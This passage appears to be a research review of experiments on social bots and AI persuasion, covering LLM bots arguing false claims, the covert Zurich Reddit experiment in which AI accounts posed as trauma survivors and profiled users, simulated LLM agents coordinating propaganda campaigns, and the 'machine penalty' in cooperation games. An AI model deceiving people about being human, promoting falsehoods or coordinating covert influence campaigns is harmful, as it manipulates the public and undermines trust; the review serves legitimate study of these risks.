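The bot in Proma and colleagues' study argued for the truth only because the researchers supplied the correct label for each statement. The model had two versions of its instructions, one for proving a statement and one for disproving it. If the labels were reversed, the same program would look for articles supporting a false claim and present them in the style it predicted the reader would like. People who followed the bot would then keep seeing it in their later feeds, as they did with the accurate bot. Proma and colleagues identify this risk but did not test it.

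Real news reports would often fail to support a false claim, which might hold such a bot back, though perhaps not by much. In one sample message, the accurate bot argued that US population trends had recovered since 2020, but its evidence was that the pandemic had receded and the public health emergency had ended, neither of which is about population trends.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that, in one-to-one conversations, several leading models could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it when their instructions allowed lying. People rated the model that promoted a conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused the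 task.

Participants in that work also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while conversations that promoted one hardly changed them. If people behave the same way on real platforms, they may pass on a bot's corrections more readily than the false beliefs it plants.

Lee and Lee's main analysis does not separate people who began with a correct belief about a factual statement from people who began with a wrong one. Comparing the two groups would show whether a bloc of agents can talk someone out of a correct belief. Half of the factual statements were true and half were false, and the opposing agents took whichever side the person had not. When the person was right at the start, the opposing agents therefore argued for something false, and in the majority condition all three agents did so.

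No network experiment seems to have used a bot that argues for false claims in a group of people. The closest is *Sword and Shield* (2025), in which one person in each of five groups spread disinformation with a chatbot's help. The influence of the disinformation varied widely. One spreader avoided challenge by being friendly and telling personal stories. Another lost credibility after a group member asked the chatbot whether the claims were accurate and it answered "No". Five groups are too few to tell which outcome is typical. However, one sceptical member of a group can warn the others, which can't happen when a person talks to a model alone.

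### Changing what a recommendation system shows

If a platform uses every account's posts and clicks to learn what people like to read, a bot that behaves oddly could also change what the platform shows to people who have never encountered the bot.

Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) explored this idea in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, using a simulation with no human participants. Each of 100 simulated people had an opinion between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant undecided. Most started fairly close to 0.5, while the bot's opinion stayed at 0.8. In each step, a recommendation system showed every simulated person the one opinion from somebody else that it predicted they would engage with. It learned to predict this from everyone's past engagement. The simulated people tended to engage with opinions that were extreme or close to their own, and they changed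 their minds only when they engaged.

The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random numbers. The bot shifted the average opinion by more than 10 percentage points, and nearly everyone's opinion moved towards the bot's. With the bot present, the system also learned to give less weight to how far an opinion was from the reader's own, so it became more likely to show people views unlike their own.

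The title promises influence "without direct human-bot interaction", but the simulation had plenty of contact. In an average step, two people engaged with the bot's opinion. Over the 90 steps in which opinions could change, that comes to about 180 contacts, or nearly two per person. The rule for changing an opinion shows how far these could go. Someone with opinion *T* who engages with an expressed opinion *E* moves to

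*TO*/(*TO* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *O*)), where *O* = 0.5 + 0.2 × (*E* − 0.5).

For the bot, *E* is 0.8 and *O* is 0.56. One contact moves an undecided person from 0.50 to 0.56, and a second moves them to 0.62. This 12-point shift is about as large as the average shift in the whole population, so direct contact could account for much of the effect.

Pescetelli and colleagues also did not test a bot with a recommendation system that chose opinions at random. Both of their conditions used a system that learned, so comparing them shows the bot's total effect but not how much of it passed through the recommendations.

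The rule also makes simulated people easy to sway by repetition. Ten contacts with the bot would take an undecided person to 0.92, well past the bot's own 0.8, because the rule treats each repeat of the same opinion as new evidence. The researchers describe these people as rational, but a rational person would learn little from hearing the same source repeat a view ten times. When the researchers removed the bot after 40 steps, the shift remaining at step 100 was much smaller, so in this model the bot had to keep posting to keep its influence.

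The simulation measures a group outcome, the average opinion of a population, but the population is not made up of real people. The closest evidence from real people is the voter game, in which changing whose voting intentions people saw was enough to shift the vote. To test whether one bot can shift a collective result by misleading a recommendation system, researchers would need an experiment with a real feed, in which the system uses the bot's posts to make recommendations but some participants never see those posts.

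## Bots on live social platforms

People in the paid games had one task and a few neighbours to watch. On Twitter or Reddit, a bot's message competes for attention with everything else on the screen, and nobody loses a bonus by ignoring it. Experiments on these platforms have mostly found small effects or none. They also measure individuals much better than groups, so they provide little evidence about whether a few bots can change a whole community.

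### What a field experiment gains and loses

In a field experiment, researchers change something for people going about their ordinary lives. On a social platform, they can spend weeks observing what people post among friends and strangers whose opinions matter to them, whereas most laboratory sessions last minutes.

Researchers who run bot experiments on live social platforms give up much of their control. They do not build the network, and they usually cannot tell who has seen a message. Some of the accounts that receive or answer the messages may be other people's bots. The platform can also change its rules during the experiment.

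The group outcome is the hardest thing to measure. Shirado and Christakis could run the colour game with 20 groups per condition, but researchers can't repeat an experiment on separate copies of Reddit. They could in principle add bots to some whole forums and not others, but they have generally treated individual people or posts and compared them with others on the same platform. If the treatment spreads from person to person, it may reach the control group as well, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

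### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether a small reward changes how people behave on Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums, and whether it matters if the reward comes from a bot. They chose 12 large forums on everyday subjects such as personal finance, books and travel. Their software looked for posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users that were less than 12 hours old and had drawn little response, and it screened out sensitive topics.

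The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 of these contributions to nine conditions, with 263 to 275 in each. Contributions in the control condition received nothing. The others received a Reddit award, a badge that cost the researchers $1 and that any reader could see. Only the recipient saw who had given it and why. The accompanying message opened with either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop", and then gave one of four reasons:

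- the recipient's clear reasoning and logic
- their emotional tone and empathy
- their moral intuition and integrity
- a lottery that their post had won that day.

The same software ran both the "human" and bot accounts, and the reason for the award was unrelated to what the person had written.

None of the eight awards significantly increased how often or how much people wrote in the next 12 hours. Oda and colleagues also looked at the votes and replies that other users gave to the recipient's later contributions, which is the closest the experiment comes to a group outcome. Across all their measures, they report four differences from the control group with *p* below 0.05:

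| Award | Measure | Compared with no award | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, lottery | Number of contributions | Lower | 0.027 |
| Bot, lottery | Total words written | Lower | 0.009 |
| Bot, lottery | Positive tone | Lower | 0.037 |
| Human, moral praise | Votes received | Higher | 0.048 |

These *p*-values are uncorrected. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but dropped the correction after seeing mostly null results. They acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise would disappear if the correction were applied. Eight kinds of award and nine measures allow 72 comparisons with the control group. If awards had no effect, about 3.6 of these comparisons would be expected to give *p*-values below 0.05 by chance.

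The harm from the bot's lottery award is also uncertain. Its lowest *p*-value, 0.009, rises to 0.072 when corrected only for the eight awards tested on that measure. The three results for this award are not independent evidence, since people who contribute less often also write fewer words. The effect was small. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person with the award has a more favourable change in number of contributions than a randomly chosen person without it about 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the award did nothing.

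The clearest result was that recipients were significantly more likely to answer a private message from a human account than one from a bot, usually to say thank you. They also answered the human account less often when it mentioned a lottery than when it praised their logic (*p* = 0.003, which would remain significant after correction for all six pairs of reasons). So people noticed who had sent the award and the reason given. Their lower reply rate to the bot doesn't show that it influenced them less, because people have little reason to thank a program.

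The awards looked more beneficial among recipients who wrote back to a human account, but this comparison would show a benefit even if the awards had no effect. Those recipients were evidently still using the site, while the control group included people who had logged off for the day.

Activity on Reddit comes in bursts, and Oda and colleagues selected people who had just posted, so activity fell afterwards in every condition, including the control. The bursts also make small effects hard to detect. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations between conditions, so they could easily have missed a weaker effect.

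An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards do increase people's effort. It used anonymous awards, a sample three times as large, and only one award condition and a control. It took place before Reddit overhauled its award system, and Reddit also changed its award notifications halfway through the newer experiment. Oda and colleagues speculate that users have become more cynical about online gestures that take little effort, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

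A much larger experiment also found little effect. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, followed 28,457 Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to the treated users with a relevant remark, a link to a reliable news site and a suggestion to follow a news account. The treated users followed slightly more news accounts, and those whose bot appeared to be a woman liked slightly more news posts. These increases were mostly among people who already posted about politics. The bots had no effect on how often people posted or liked political content, and they drew only 241 replies. The bots used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and current models might write more engaging replies. The large sample makes low statistical power a less likely explanation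 for the weak results.

### Three earlier experiments on Twitter

Some bots on Twitter (now X) changed what people posted. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, looked for white men who had sent a racial slur to another user. He then replied to each man from an account he controlled, saying that such language hurts real people. He called these accounts bots, though he chose their targets by hand after checking each profile. Each account had a cartoon picture of a white or black man, and either 500 to 550 followers, most of them bought, or no more than ten.

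Of the 242 men in the experiment, only those rebuked by a white man with many followers significantly reduced their use of the slur. In the first week, they used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after allowing for earlier use. Over a month, the difference was 0.11, and after two months it was no longer significant. The estimates for the other three kinds of account were also reductions, though not significant ones. Each group had only about 50 men, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the rebuker's race and number of followers affected the result.

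The rebukes could also backfire. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, a rebuke from a bot posing as a black man with few followers was followed by 0.28 more uses of the slur a day in the first week. Munger had also planned to test whether the rebukes affected the men's contacts, but this was too difficult technically.

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues used 39 bots that worked together and posed as people in the San Francisco area. By late 2014, the bots had gathered about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots. The bots then spread eight new hashtags, most of which encouraged something pleasant or healthy, such as getting a flu vaccination. One promoted a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in town.

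The researchers compared two explanations of how hashtags spread. In simple contagion, every exposure has the same independent chance *ρ* of producing a retweet, so the chance after *k* exposures is

1 − (1 − *ρ*)*ᵏ*.

In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance, *ρ*, of leading to a retweet. With *ρ* = 1%, five exposures give a 4.9% chance, whether they come from one account or five. In complex contagion, the chance depends on the number of different accounts and rises faster as that number approaches a threshold. The complex model fitted the retweets better under every assumption the researchers tried about how many tweets people see.

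This suggests that several bots can achieve more together than one bot repeating itself. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. The bots all followed the same people, who chose which bots to follow back. Someone who follows back six strangers may also be more willing to retweet them. Retweeting a post also doesn't show that someone changed their opinion, and the researchers had to estimate who had seen what.

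In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed the opinions of 1,652 Democrats and Republicans and offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing side. Participants had consented to the study but did not know in advance what the bot would post. Further payments for weekly quizzes gave them a reason to read the messages with some of the attention that people give to a paid game.

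Republicans who received the offer, including those who did not accept it, became on average 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the difference in size between the two shifts is only borderline significant, at roughly 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.05.

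Later experiments on Facebook do not support a general rule that seeing opposing views hardens people's own. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election. The users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a separate two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced hostility between the parties.

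### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they give its writer a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments there. They did not tell the members or the moderators, although the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed automation.

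*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model chose the most promising one, and the account posted it after a random delay. In one of three conditions, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could appeal to them. In another, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that in some comments the bots posed as rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black people opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

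The bots had finished posting before the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, although people often describe the experiment as discontinued. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers' draft put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. There is good reason not to rely on that figure, because people choose which posts to answer and how hard to try, so the human comments are not a randomised control group. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. A delta also records one person's public concession, and nobody measured whether the forum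 as a whole came to think or argue differently.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had released. About 67% mentioned a social identity, such as a group the other person might belong to, or claimed one for the writer. Sixty-five percent appealed to personal experience, which a program posing as a person could not have had. Three quarters cited outside sources, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction.

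These figures show the kinds of comments the system produced when its makers selected for persuasiveness, but not which tactics worked, because the analysis does not link the labels to deltas. The released archive also doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, so the effect of profiling the posters remains unknown. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the bots relied on authority and disagreement far more than people do, but the figures for people come from other studies of the forum, not from the same discussions.

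The researchers' claims about psychological tactics go beyond what their counts support. They describe confirmation bias, the habit of dismissing evidence against one's view, as especially common in the comments, but their table lists it in 24% of them, making it the fifth most common of the eight biases they looked for. Two human checkers mostly agreed with the model's labels for these biases, but the researchers had revised the instructions using the same sample, so the model is probably less accurate on other comments.

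### Consent after the Reddit case

Other bot experiments have also run without their subjects' consent, so this alone does not set the Zurich experiment apart. Munger did not get consent, and he did not tell his subjects afterwards, partly because he did not want to identify himself to known harassers. Oda and colleagues also worked without consent, and planned to post publicly about the experiment instead of contacting each person. Ethics boards approved both Munger's study and Oda's.

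The Zurich researchers did more things that could harm people. They profiled individuals, invented experiences of trauma and argued with people about personal subjects in a forum that had banned bot accounts. Pursuit reports that the university's ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval to switch to personalised replies. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers also did not follow some of the committee's recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

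*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), a Horizons interview on research ethics, proposes treating a forum like a school or a village, where researchers first ask whoever is responsible for the community. The interviewee also thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classified as low-risk. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the Zurich committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with the communities beforehand.

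Members who are asked for consent first may behave differently because they expect bots. But Bail and colleagues showed that people can agree to receive a bot's messages without knowing what the messages will contain. Covert experiments also have drawbacks. The Zurich experiment deceived people and produced no usable estimate of persuasion. Reddit then improved its detection tools, which may also catch other researchers' accounts. Two of the "human" accounts that Oda and colleagues used became invisible to other users six months into the experiment. The researchers decided against collecting more data because the awards did not appear to benefit anyone.

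### The argument about coordinated AI accounts

None of these experiments tested a large group of AI accounts that pretend to be independent people and push the same view. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that such groups, which they call swarms, could manufacture the appearance of public agreement. In their definition, a swarm's accounts keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. They present the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments act. Their argument rests on five claims:

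1. AI agents can run and coordinate many such accounts.
2. Platforms and users will often fail to recognise them.
3. People who see many seemingly independent accounts agree will change their own views or behaviour.
4. These changes will spread to people who had no contact with the accounts.
5. The total effect will be large enough to damage elections or trust in institutions.

The evidence for coordination comes from a simulation without people. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a social network of 50 LLM agents, in which ten had to promote a candidate and a hashtag and 40 played ordinary users. In the first version, the ten campaigners were given only their goal. In the second, they were also given their teammates' names, and in the third, they also held a planning session every five steps. The researchers ran each version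 three times.

| | Goal only | Teammates' names | Planning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that agents who knew their teammates coordinated nearly as well as agents who planned together, even without guidance on how to coordinate. Yet their appendix says that version's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination", so the names alone may not explain the difference from agents who knew only the goal. Those agents already sent 82% of their re-shares to teammates, compared with about 18% expected from re-sharing at random, so much of the coordination needed neither names nor instructions.

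The simulation makes it plausible that agents can organise a campaign with little supervision. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. But the "ordinary users" were the same language model with different instructions, so their use of the hashtag is not evidence that people would adopt it.

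The Zurich accounts posted for four months, and the moderators learned of them from the researchers. Those accounts did not have to act together, however, and coordination leaves traces that could help detection. In the USC simulation, the campaigners' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents (similarity scores of about 0.90 versus 0.62), and became slightly more alike as coordination increased. Schroeder and colleagues expect real swarms to vary their wording and timing to avoid detection. The simulated agents were not told to hide, so the experiment did not test how well they could coordinate while hiding.

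The claim about apparent agreement has the most experimental support, but most of it comes from small groups. Committed minorities changed conventions in the naming game, but people choosing what to believe have more reason to hold out than people choosing between two equally good names. Lee and Lee's unanimous agents also seem to have pushed some people away. The closest evidence from a live platform is the retweets that Mønsted and colleagues recorded, though the doubts about who chose to follow several bots apply here too.

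The Zurich experiment would not show whether ten accounts persuade better than one, even if its results were sound. Its 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so people almost always met one bot at a time. LLM messages can change individual opinions in laboratory conversations, but that does not show that adding accounts makes them more persuasive. A test would need to vary how many accounts make the same case to people who have agreed to take part.

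Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2017 colour game as evidence that influence spreads through a network, but there is only weak evidence that its bots influenced people beyond their neighbours. Neither Suri and Watts nor Liu and colleagues found a reliable effect beyond immediate neighbours in public goods games.

No experiment has tested whether a swarm could change an election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter that found 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They say such campaigns were limited partly because human operators are expensive and slow, and that AI would remove those limits. This would help if the 2016 campaign reached few people because it posted too little or adapted too slowly. But if its posts mostly reached a small audience that sought out such material, more posts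 might only reach the same people more often. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that the campaign aimed to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout could miss.

Human operators may remain useful to such campaigns for some time. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, a mix of AI and human operators is more likely in the near term, with AI supplying volume and people supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement.

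## What happens when people know it is a bot

In most network experiments, researchers hide the bots, so the results might depend on people mistaking a program for a person. When researchers tell people, truthfully or not, that a partner is a machine, people often cooperate less, a gap known as the machine penalty. The penalty is substantial in several games, most of them with two players, but Shirado and Christakis did not detect it in the two network games where they disclosed their bots.

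### Why a label might matter

People may treat a machine worse than a person even when they expect it to behave well. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a two-player game once. In one of the games, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either.

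People might ignore a known bot's suggestions or see little point in punishing it. They may instead respond only to what it does, because a colour clash with a bot delays the group's bonus just as much as one with a person. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that people may cooperate out of a habit from daily life, which they extend to machines unless something makes them stop and think.

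Researchers usually have to deceive participants to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour, by telling them that a program is a person or that a person is a program.

### Labelled bots in the network games

Shirado and Christakis tested disclosure in the colour game by running 20 more sessions with central 10% bots, on the same networks as the undisclosed sessions. The 340 players saw a "B" on any neighbour that was a bot but did not know how the bots would behave.

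The median time was 153.4 seconds with disclosed bots and 103.1 seconds with undisclosed ones. (The researchers call these figures means, but 103.1 is the median of the undisclosed sessions.) The difference was not significant in a log-rank test (*p* = 0.435) or in a comparison of sessions on the same network (*p* = 0.507). The researchers concluded that the bots had the same effect when people knew about them.

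Twenty sessions per condition are too few to establish that. If about as many groups solved the game with disclosed bots as with undisclosed ones, the log-rank result implies that the groups with disclosed bots finished at roughly 0.76 times the rate of the others, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.5. By the same rough method, undisclosed bots made groups finish at about 2.3 times the rate of groups without bots. Disclosure would cancel that benefit if it cut the rate to 0.44 times the undisclosed rate, which is just inside the interval. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no harm to the loss of the whole benefit.

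The slower times are also not good evidence that labelling the bots did harm. The researchers repeated the bot condition that had done best out of nine, and its first result was probably helped by luck. A repeat would tend to be slower even if nobody had seen a label.

Some players did react to the label, but in different ways. One tried to work more with the human neighbours, assuming the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots resolve conflicts with their other neighbours. Opposite reactions like these could leave the group's average time unchanged.

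Shirado and Christakis ran eight sessions of the 2020 public goods game in which 128 people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions about ties came from bots. The bots followed the cutting rule, which offers people the chance to drop a defector. The researchers report that knowing about the bots did not undermine their effect.

With only eight sessions, the experiment could still have missed a sizeable loss. In the undisclosed cutting groups, the published *p*-value implies that the change in cooperation varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If the disclosed groups varied as much, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be about 19 points either way. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 50 sessions, or 800 people, per version.

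But this bot had a much larger effect to begin with. The change in cooperation was 48 points better with undisclosed cutting bots than without bots, so a loss of 19 points would leave more than half the benefit. The 2020 study is better evidence than the colour game that a disclosed bot can still help a group.

Shirado and Christakis tested labels only with the cutting rule, and did not tell players about the single bot with five ties. Players had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, so they could not defect against a labelled bot while cooperating with people. They could also see whether the person a bot suggested dropping had just defected, so they did not need to trust the bot.

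### Two players and fifty rounds

Disclosing that a partner was a bot clearly reduced cooperation in a two-player game. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single partner. Of the 350 paired with a person, 170 were told so and 180 believed that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 paired with a bot, 188 were told so and 160 believed that their partner was a person.

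The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. Averaged over games where the partner was labelled a bot and games where the partner was labelled a person, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with another person. Cooperation declined over the game when two people played each other, but stayed steady when a person played the bot.

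People cooperated more with a bot they believed was human than with a real person. When they thought their partner was a bot, they cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which more than cancelled the bot's advantage. For much of the game, they cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a person, and the gap closed only because cooperation between people had fallen.

The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round, before either player had seen the other move. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, even when their partner had made the same moves. The first-round estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect grew, but people evidently did not judge their partner on its moves alone.

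The 10 points include both the direct effect of the label and the bot's response to how the person plays. S++ keeps an estimate of its payoff, and when that estimate falls, it becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. This estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A person's small initial reluctance to cooperate can therefore reduce cooperation on both sides over 50 rounds.

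### Helping a machine, and being trusted for it

People may be less generous to bots partly because of reputation. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a helper either splits some money equally with a beneficiary who has none or keeps it all. A punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take half the money of a helper who did not share. A fourth player, the trustor, then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send to that player. The recipient gets three times that amount and chooses how much to return.

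Everyone knew which players were bots. The researchers measured how much trust people gained by sharing as the difference between what trustors sent to helpers who shared and what they sent to helpers who did not. They measured the trust gained by punishing in the same way.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
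| Trust gained by sharing (percentage points) | 54 | 36 |
| Trust gained by punishing (percentage points) | 21 | 5 |

All four differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Trustors mainly judged people less harshly for refusing to help a bot than for refusing to help a person. They sent 27% of their money to someone who had refused a bot and 14% to someone who had refused a person. They sent 63% to someone who had shared with a bot and 68% to someone who had shared with a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

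Bots fared better when they acted generously than when they needed help. Bot helpers gained 45 points of trust by sharing, compared with 54 for human helpers. Punishing also increased trust in bots about as much as it did in people, and punishers treated selfish bots and selfish people similarly.

When people share money with a bot, it may go to nobody. People in the first of the five studies mostly thought that bots do not want money, although they expected bots to act as if they did. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested whether it matters who gets the money, using 1,198 participants. Participants cared much more about a machine partner's payoff when they knew that a person would receive it than when they knew that nobody would. The size of the machine penalty may therefore depend on what experimenters tell participants about where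 the machine's earnings go. The paper also reviews more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines, which differ widely in how the machine's earnings are handled and explained to participants.

### Groups of people who think they are playing with machines

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) measured the penalty in a public goods game. The 1,988 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each person received 20 tokens a round, and the software multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group. Every player was human, but in some groups each person believed the other three were machines. The table shows how much less people gave in those groups.

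| What players could see or do | Gap in tokens out of 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

All the players were human, so the gap could not come from how machines play. It may still exaggerate one person's reaction to the label, because all four players in a group believed they were the only human, and each person's lower contributions could have discouraged the other three. The researchers also recruited for different conditions on different days instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the people recruited could have affected the gaps between conditions.

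When people believed that only one or two of the others in their group were machines, they contributed as much as people who knew that everyone was human. This is the comparison closest to a few disclosed bots among many people, but the researchers describe it as exploratory and tested it only in the version where players saw totals.

### What reduces the penalty

A reward or punishment cost the giver 4 tokens and raised or lowered the recipient's earnings by 12. When both were available, Makovi and colleagues found no clear gap between people who thought they were playing with machines and people who thought they were playing with humans. They suggest that the first group had been testing how little they could give and still earn rewards, and that the threat of punishment stopped them. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

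The benefit of combining the two tools is uncertain. With both tools, people gave 1.8 tokens more to supposed machines than with only one (*p* = 0.025), and 1.0 token less to people (*p* = 0.170). If both estimates are right, over a third of the narrowing in the gap between the two came from lower contributions in the groups who knew their partners were human. The published intervals also imply that the gap was 2.2 tokens smaller with both tools than with punishment alone, with a margin of error of about 2.5 tokens, so punishment alone might do as well.

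Telling people about social norms had a modest effect in the 2023 studies. In one, trustors read that 93% of people thought helpers should share, and the trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 to 55 points. In another, they read that a majority thought so, and the trust that people gained by sharing with bots rose from 37 to 46 points. Neither study reproduced the other's significant result. Makovi and colleagues excluded readers who did not believe the message. In the second of these studies, this removed 22% of the people who saw it but nobody from the control group. This could bias the comparison, because people who believe what researchers tell them may be more trusting in general.

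Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 people who knew their partner was a bot that the data suggested they would be better off treating it as a human. These people cooperated no more than those who had not received this advice.

How a bot behaves may matter more than whether people know it is a bot. In Wang, Song and colleagues' *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, after exchanging messages. Some played with people and others with GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents balanced their own interests against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

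When the researchers told students that a partner was an agent, students cooperated about as much with fair agents as with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated. The results were similar among students who knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine.

Even the fair agents faced some penalty. Students agreed to cooperate with them more often than with people, but also broke those agreements more often. There may also be a small gap in cooperation that the comparison, with 144 people on each side, could not detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner that is willing to cooperate but not unconditionally. They did not vary promise-breaking separately, so the fair agents may have succeeded for another reason.

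### Fitting the results together

The penalty seems to depend on who gains when a person cooperates and what cooperating costs.

| Experiment | Who else gains | Costly to the person? | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game, three labelled bots | The whole group | No | None detected |
| Network game, labelled cutting bots | Human neighbours and a bot | Yes | None detected |
| Public goods game, one labelled AI (Mutzner and colleagues) | Two people and a bot | Yes | None detected |
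| Public goods game, one or two supposed machines | People and supposed machines | Yes | None detected |
| Public goods game, three supposed machines | Only supposed machines | Yes | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less out of 20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma over 50 rounds | Only the partner | Yes | About 10 points less cooperation |
| Sharing money with a beneficiary | Only the beneficiary | Yes | 59% share instead of 86% |

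One interpretation is that people withhold cooperation when it requires a sacrifice and would benefit only machines. If people would benefit too, withholding it also hurts them, and the label matters less. People have little reason to withhold cooperation when interests hardly conflict, as in the discussions where Vuk and colleagues labelled their bot as an AI.

Whether people can identify a bot's actions explains less. In the 2025 experiment, the gap was similar whether people saw only the total or each player's contribution. But all the other players in those groups had the same label, so identifying a bot's actions might matter more when it is one player among several people.

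The pattern could also arise simply because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of machines and the experiments with few machines were too small to detect it. Three supposed machines lowered contributions by 12 to 20% of the endowment, so one might lower them by 4 to 7%. The result from Mutzner and colleagues does not rule out a reduction in the lower part of that range.

A modified version of the 2020 network game could test this interpretation. Researchers would use the same cooperative bots in every session but vary whether people know about them. Some groups would make a single choice for all neighbours, as in the original, and others would choose separately for each neighbour. If the interpretation is right, knowing about the bots should reduce cooperation with them mainly when people choose separately. A similar fall under both rules would count against it. With about 50 sessions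 in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need about 3,200 people.

### When disclosure makes a bot less effective

The evidence that disclosing a bot makes it less effective comes mainly from the repeated two-player game, where hiding the bot's identity raised cooperation by about 10 points. People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so participants may have earned less when they knew they were playing with a bot. Nobody has shown that disclosure does harm in the network games, though the tests could have missed it.

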